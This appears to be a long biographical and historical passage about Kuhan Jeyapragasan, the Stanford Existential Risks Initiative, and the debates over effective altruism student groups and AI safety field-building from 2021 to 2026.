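Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, probably from 2021, recommended SERI to donors. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thought SERI could train future experts and encourage other leading universities to start similar programmes. However, it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's research, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had also given it money for other work. The two organisations' recommendations of SERI were therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Founders Pledge warned that students might need many years to have any effect on the world, and that SERI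 would be only one of many influences on their careers.

In 2022 Jeyapragasan was SERI's only full-time employee. Luby and Edwards taught the course, set the overall strategy and did some of the administration, while student organisers did most of the remaining work. Edwards did not have tenure at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts for his salary. SERI was hiring postdoctoral researchers and expected to take on more organisers.

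Jeyapragasan had taken the job after asking experienced members of the movement what he should do when he graduated. He was surprised that nearly all of them told him to work full-time on community building, and that they were excited about SERI in particular. Their agreement gave him confidence, but it also meant that much of SERI's work depended on one recent graduate who might leave for a better job. He told Wiblin that he hoped to find even more valuable jobs for himself if they existed.

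### SERI today

SERI no longer depends on students who are about to graduate, but it now offers much less to people outside Stanford. Students in Brazil or the Philippines could apply for the summer fellowship in 2021, but the 2025 programme was open only to Stanford students, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. The summer 2026 fellowship offered $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time work on campus, only $500 more than in 2020, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*. Fellows have a mentor, attend weekly seminars and present a poster at the end. The application system showed 164 active applications, so there is no shortage of interest.

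A one-day symposium has replaced the large online conference. In 2025 it had room for 180 people on campus, with a live stream for everyone else. The latest was on 3 April 2026, and advance registration for on-campus places was full, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. Russell and Gottemoeller returned to speak. Two sessions had AI in their titles, two were about defence against biological threats, and others covered nuclear weapons, energy and public opinion.

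The research has also continued. The *Existential Risks* page of the Luby Lab, which works with SERI, lists 2024 papers on whether language models would escalate a military crisis and on how one disaster might set off another, as well as the proceedings of SERI's 2024 conference. The risks are much the same as those in the course Luby and Edwards first taught in 2019.

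## Regrets, advice and the turn to AI safety groups, 2022 to 2026

By the time of the 2022 interview, Jeyapragasan thought he had pushed Stanford EA too hard towards growth. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to turn the group into a "factory of impact". He ran very large programmes and did as much outreach as he could because the problems seemed so important and so few people seemed to be working on them. He spent time on newcomers that could have helped the members who already cared most. He said he might still not have fully corrected this.

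He thought the mistake was serious because impact may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or projects account for most of the good done. In an invented group of 20, one member might eventually do 100 units of good, four might do 10 each, and fifteen might do 1 each, for a total of 155. If the first member leaves because nobody has time for her, the group loses almost two-thirds of its impact. Helping her become 20% more effective would add 20 units, twice as much as recruiting ten more members who do 1 unit each.

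The same numbers are also a reason to keep advertising. Because the distribution is heavy-tailed, a group loses a lot by never finding an outstanding person, as well as by neglecting one who has joined. Jeyapragasan's regret therefore applies best to a group like Stanford's, which already had plenty of newcomers, and less well to a group with four members.

It also exposes a weakness in his 2021 advice to count highly engaged members. That count is more useful than attendance, but it gives equal weight to a member who will do 100 units of good and one who will do 1. It also stays the same when an organiser spends a term helping an existing member get better at something, so an organiser who wants to raise it has to recruit.

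### Converting people or informing them

In "Bad omens", Hawking had criticised the same measure using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The movement's leaders wanted a larger community that also reasoned well and worked well together. By the time a second-year student heard this goal, it had become "make more highly engaged members", and how well those members reasoned and worked together was hard to measure.

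Hawking illustrated the result with two imaginary newcomers. Alice has met many people with strange and clever arguments, so she disputes the assumptions in her first session. The organisers thank her, don't really answer, and build on the same assumptions the following week. Bob feels aimless, finds the arguments thrilling and hopes they are true. An organiser who needs ten new members by summer will spend the afternoon with Bob. If enough groups do this, the movement will slowly fill with people who are easy to persuade and lose people who might have noticed its mistakes.

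Some of Hawking's evidence came from friends. One had criticised the arguments in an introductory fellowship and got no satisfying reply. Another was doing a job that 80,000 Hours recommended, but had stayed out of the movement because it seemed to require total commitment or none. Hawking also disliked organisers reading from scripts and logging private conversations in databases without asking. One organiser had admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves.

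A Cambridge organiser commented that people at a nearby stall had overheard about ten groups of three calling effective altruism a cult, at a fair that 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through. Another commenter doubted that the movement should change course because of a few sarcastic teenagers, and pointed out that Alice and Bob were made up. Someone could just as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who picks another stall, the commenter said. The objection is fair, but Hawking had also explained that better evidence would be hard to get because people who leave after one talk rarely say why. Hawking suggested offering fellows who had dropped out pizza in exchange for their opinions, which would be a cheap way to start collecting evidence.

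Jeyapragasan agreed with much of the essay. He told Wiblin that he wanted members to think rigorously about how to do the most good "and then actually do it", and did not want organisers to say whatever would get people working on a chosen problem. He thought that admitting uncertainty also appealed more to the people a group most needs, who can usually tell when someone is selling them something. He sympathised with organisers too, because understanding the arguments well enough to answer an expert takes a lot of reading, and most organisers are full-time students who don't plan to do this work for a living. He liked Wiblin's suggestion of inviting more speakers who know their subjects.

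He still thought organisers could reasonably present ideas in compelling ways, and he called it a sad fact that the truth of an argument is only part of what changes people's minds. He said people find it easier to believe something when acting on it doesn't demand too much of them and the next steps look exciting. That is probably true, but it also means that a group offering friends, a paid summer and a career plan makes its conclusions easier to believe, whether or not they are right.

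In August 2023 a former president of Columbia University's group described experiencing this. Three months after getting involved, the student had flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Nearly everyone there thought AI safety was the most important problem, and there was no time to check whether they were right. The student came home convinced, became president, and only months later decided that the conviction had come mostly from social pressure.

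The president had then treated newcomers the same way. At the end of one introductory fellowship, five participants named the problem they considered most pressing in the world. One chose climate change, two global health and two AI safety, although neither of the last two had any background in AI. The president encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, and did not follow up with the other three.

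Jeyapragasan and the former president of Columbia's group both compared student groups to factories. Jeyapragasan regretted that his group had neglected its best members, while the former Columbia president questioned whether committed members had good reasons for their beliefs. An organiser who followed Jeyapragasan's advice to spend much more time with the keenest members could make the second problem worse.

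The Columbia account partly depends on Hawking's, because its author named "Bad omens" among the criticisms that had changed their mind. The author also suspected they were overestimating organisers' influence, since most people who become committed probably arrive with similar views. The complaint nevertheless recurred in 2026, when the essay *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* argued that social dynamics, such as who joins and what earns rewards, increasingly explain why members agree with one another.

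### Advice for new organisers

When Wiblin asked what mistake he could help a new organiser avoid, Jeyapragasan said it is easy to just do what student societies do. He recommended back-chaining, or planning backwards from the problem to the next useful action. The organiser first asks what problem the group is trying to solve, then what is holding up progress on it, and then whether a student group can do anything about that. The answer may be a weekly discussion, but it could also be a research project or helping one member take a term off to try a job.

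He also advised organisers to make membership useful, because he thought people often stop attending when it no longer seems worth their time. Members could pair up to check on each other's goals, as they did at Stanford, and could also review their weeks and list what was getting in their way.

His second most important lesson from Stanford was that missed opportunities are harder to see than failures. Everyone notices when a retreat goes badly, but nobody notices when an organiser never thinks of one that would have been ten times better. His remedy was to brainstorm projects regularly and pick the few worth doing, which is how SERI's conference came about. He also tried to imagine looking back in two or five years and wondering how he had missed something so important.

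Jeyapragasan borrowed an argument from Thomas Kwa, the student who visited Penn, that the effects of good decisions multiply. If choosing the right problem makes someone's work ten times as valuable and choosing the right project doubles its value, getting both right is worth 20 times as much as getting neither. Someone who gets everything right except one tenfold factor achieves only 10% of what was possible. Jeyapragasan wasn't sure how reasonable it was to expect anyone to think of every factor beforehand, and organisers can't measure these multipliers. The argument is still a good reason to take an afternoon to choose a project before working on it for a year.

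Jeyapragasan said perhaps the most important lesson was "heroic responsibility", a phrase from a popular Harry Potter fan fiction. Taking heroic responsibility means caring only whether a bad outcome happens, whereas most people feel they have done enough once they have tried hard or told whoever is in charge. He had noticed that many obviously useful things in the movement were not happening because nobody had time for them. Students who had been involved for about a year could start doing them, as they did with SERI.

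Wiblin said this struck him as "a little bit stressful", and that sometimes he wants to do what feels safe and reasonable. Jeyapragasan agreed that it was intense and said he didn't live that way all the time. Wiblin then offered a milder version, that a project in a volunteer group often won't happen unless one person decides to make it happen. An organiser can act on that without feeling guilty about everything else in the world.

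### The case for AI safety groups

Even in the 2022 interview, Jeyapragasan wanted more people to do field-building, which brings people into one problem area and trains them for it. That December he announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which he had helped set up. Over the following months he helped run MIT's AI alignment group and worked with Harvard's AI safety team. Their activities included a retreat, two technical bootcamps and a three-week research programme on AI strategy.

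In June 2023 he compared AI safety field building with effective altruism community building in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*. At MIT, AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The gap was even wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions, along with students who had significant research experience, took part in the AI programmes, but very few such students took part in the effective altruism ones. He thought Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, though probably with smaller ratios.

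Graduate students and professors were also more interested in AI safety groups, which he attributed to the technical content. Organisers had to learn the subject, which helped them move into research later. Students could worry about AI without first accepting any theory about helping distant strangers or future generations. Effective altruism's reputation had also suffered after scandals, including the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. But this put off fewer students at top universities than he had expected.

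Fivefold applications are an impressive result, but many people at MIT want to learn about AI for all sorts of reasons. An effective altruism programme asks applicants to rethink their careers, while an AI programme also teaches skills they could use at almost any technology company. The two programmes would yield the same number of people doing valuable work if applicants to the smaller one were five times as likely to end up doing it, but nobody had yet followed the students for long enough to know. Jeyapragasan also assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the most effective way to do good, so his comparison gives little guidance to someone whose priority is malaria.

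He had doubts about the turn to AI safety groups. The groups were new, the samples were small, and effective altruism had a longer record. People with strong ethical commitments might be more likely to stick with a difficult career than people who were alarmed or fascinated by AI. He thought many of the people who would have the most impact had joined effective altruism first and moved to AI later. In his experience, AI safety groups also put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and emphasizing it there felt slightly unnatural. AI risk was also suddenly in the news, so students might hear about it without any group's help.

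The most serious doubt was that some recruits would end up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Jeyapragasan guessed that field-building could do good even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, because so many people were already building AI that a few more would hardly matter. When a commenter asked what ratio he expected, he seems to have replied that he guessed about one capabilities researcher for every 20 in safety, but didn't really trust the number. Other commenters found this too optimistic. Some knew people who had trained for safety work, then either couldn't find a safety job or didn't want one, and went into capabilities. One had heard SERI MATS participants joke about doing this.

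Another commenter suggested, as a first test, that field-building should not worsen the existing ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers, which they put at around 20 to 1. This test is very lenient, since a programme that sent ten graduates into capabilities for every one it sent into safety would pass, even though most of its graduates would be doing the work its founders feared. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one more capabilities researcher speeds up AI development, and nobody in the discussion had a good estimate.

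Commenters also objected to the overall strategy. One warned against putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket", in case the worry about AI looked overblown ten years later. Another thought Jeyapragasan had made it sound as if the movement had to choose, when funders could try out AI safety groups for a couple of years without abandoning established ones. This commenter added that people who join effective altruism often stay for a long time and give a lot to it, which AI safety groups had yet to match. Jeyapragasan's conclusion was more moderate than some of these replies implied, since he wanted to direct more of the available resources to AI safety while keeping effective altruism groups going.

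### How people enter AI safety

The best numbers on what student groups contribute come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. They included staff at AI companies and research organisations and some promising people early in their careers. Each respondent listed four influences without a menu to choose from. A member of the funder's grantmaking team published the results in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Some of them were:

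| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 37 | 11% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |

University groups came first in the survey, which supports Jeyapragasan's decision to spend years on them. The open-ended question is a strength because respondents had to recall the group without a prompt. But the survey reached only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. It cannot show how many students went to the same meetings and did something else, or how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving was also partly evaluating its own grants, and 60% of respondents listed at least one programme it funded.

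The survey can't settle his 2023 argument either. Its author cautioned that it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and was not up-to-date evidence. Most of the AI safety groups were too new to have shaped many careers by then, so the 25% probably reflects effective altruism groups more than the AI safety groups he had come to prefer.

Later writers have nevertheless relied heavily on the survey. A 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours used it to argue that field-building works. *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative for help finding students to start groups at universities without one, used it to make the same argument. Both repeat the survey's figures and don't independently confirm them.

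80,000 Hours estimated that a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than 1,000 did by 2025. It also reported that BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, had reached over 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time AI safety jobs. These figures are consistent only if almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course or, as seems more likely, if BlueDot counts jobs more generously. The reviewers then estimated that the courses accounted for nearly 100 careers, but this depends entirely on their assumption that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field.

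In a later comment on the forum, Jeyapragasan gave student organisers some of the credit for BlueDot, MATS and the movement's virtual courses, writing that taking university organising seriously was "upstream of" them. He thought people still undervalued organising compared with research.

More direct evidence comes from *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026), by Khire, yix and colleagues. More than 15 of the group's members found roles in AI safety that year, which the organisers called an outlier. Their advice was to look deliberately for talented people in the introductory fellowship and then invest heavily in them. This is close to what Jeyapragasan wished he had done at Stanford, and it suggests that a group doesn't have to choose between newcomers and its best members if it uses the fellowship to find its best members. However, one exceptional year at one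 technical university can't show how often this works.

Funders seem convinced. Kairos, an organisation founded in mid-2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, began by supporting university groups and has since raised $50 million. Yet most students in its Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains them to build such groups, have gone on to research. Kairos and another organisation estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and around 300 would complete fellowships for other kinds of work. An organiser who worked backwards from those numbers might spend less time steering students into research and more time looking for good managers and future organisers.

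### Democracy and the 2025 talk

Jeyapragasan has since changed focus again. On his forum profile, kuhanj, he describes his work as strengthening democracy and effective altruism community building. He has argued that American presidential elections matter and that people can influence them. He also thinks the movement relies too much on neglectedness, the rule of thumb that an extra person does more good on a problem few others are working on. Elections attract a lot of money and attention, but people he knows who worked on them kept finding surprising opportunities.

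He has also become less willing to defer to the movement. He took the SERI job partly on experienced members' advice, but years later he wrote in a comment that it had been liberating to trust his own judgement and stop relying on funders and organisations to tell him how much good he was doing.

In October 2025 he published *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk he had given at a retreat for university organisers. He argued that effective altruists put too much effort into making a fixed amount of altruism more effective, and too little into helping people care more. He thought that people who care more will want to be effective anyway, whereas talking about effectiveness can weaken their desire to help. He doubted that getting "a few dozen more people to do MATS" would be enough to change the world's direction.

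He advised organisers to enjoy the work and let it show. He asked them to imagine a student meeting a group whose leaders were stressed, guilty and organising out of obligation, and then one whose leaders were kind, funny and close friends with a serious purpose. When he first learned about effective altruism, he had sometimes felt so guilty about the lives he might have saved that he compared himself to a serial killer. Meditation had helped him, and during the talk he asked everyone to spend a minute appreciating their own intention to do good.

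He also called for more heroic responsibility, but commenters objected. One argued that if 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole thing and manages 0.01%, 99% of it remains. They thought that people who feel responsible for everything take on too much, cut corners and undervalue ordinary work such as management. Another worried about burnout and said that years of meditation had not transformed them. They also thought the movement might put newcomers off by seeming to ask so much of them, as it had with Hawking's friend.

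Jeyapragasan replied that the world suffers far more from people taking too little responsibility than too much, though failures of the first kind are harder to see. But he wrote that he didn't "really resonate with heroic responsibility" or with the idea that everything was his fault. He tried to do whatever would help most, within reasonable limits and in cooperation with others.
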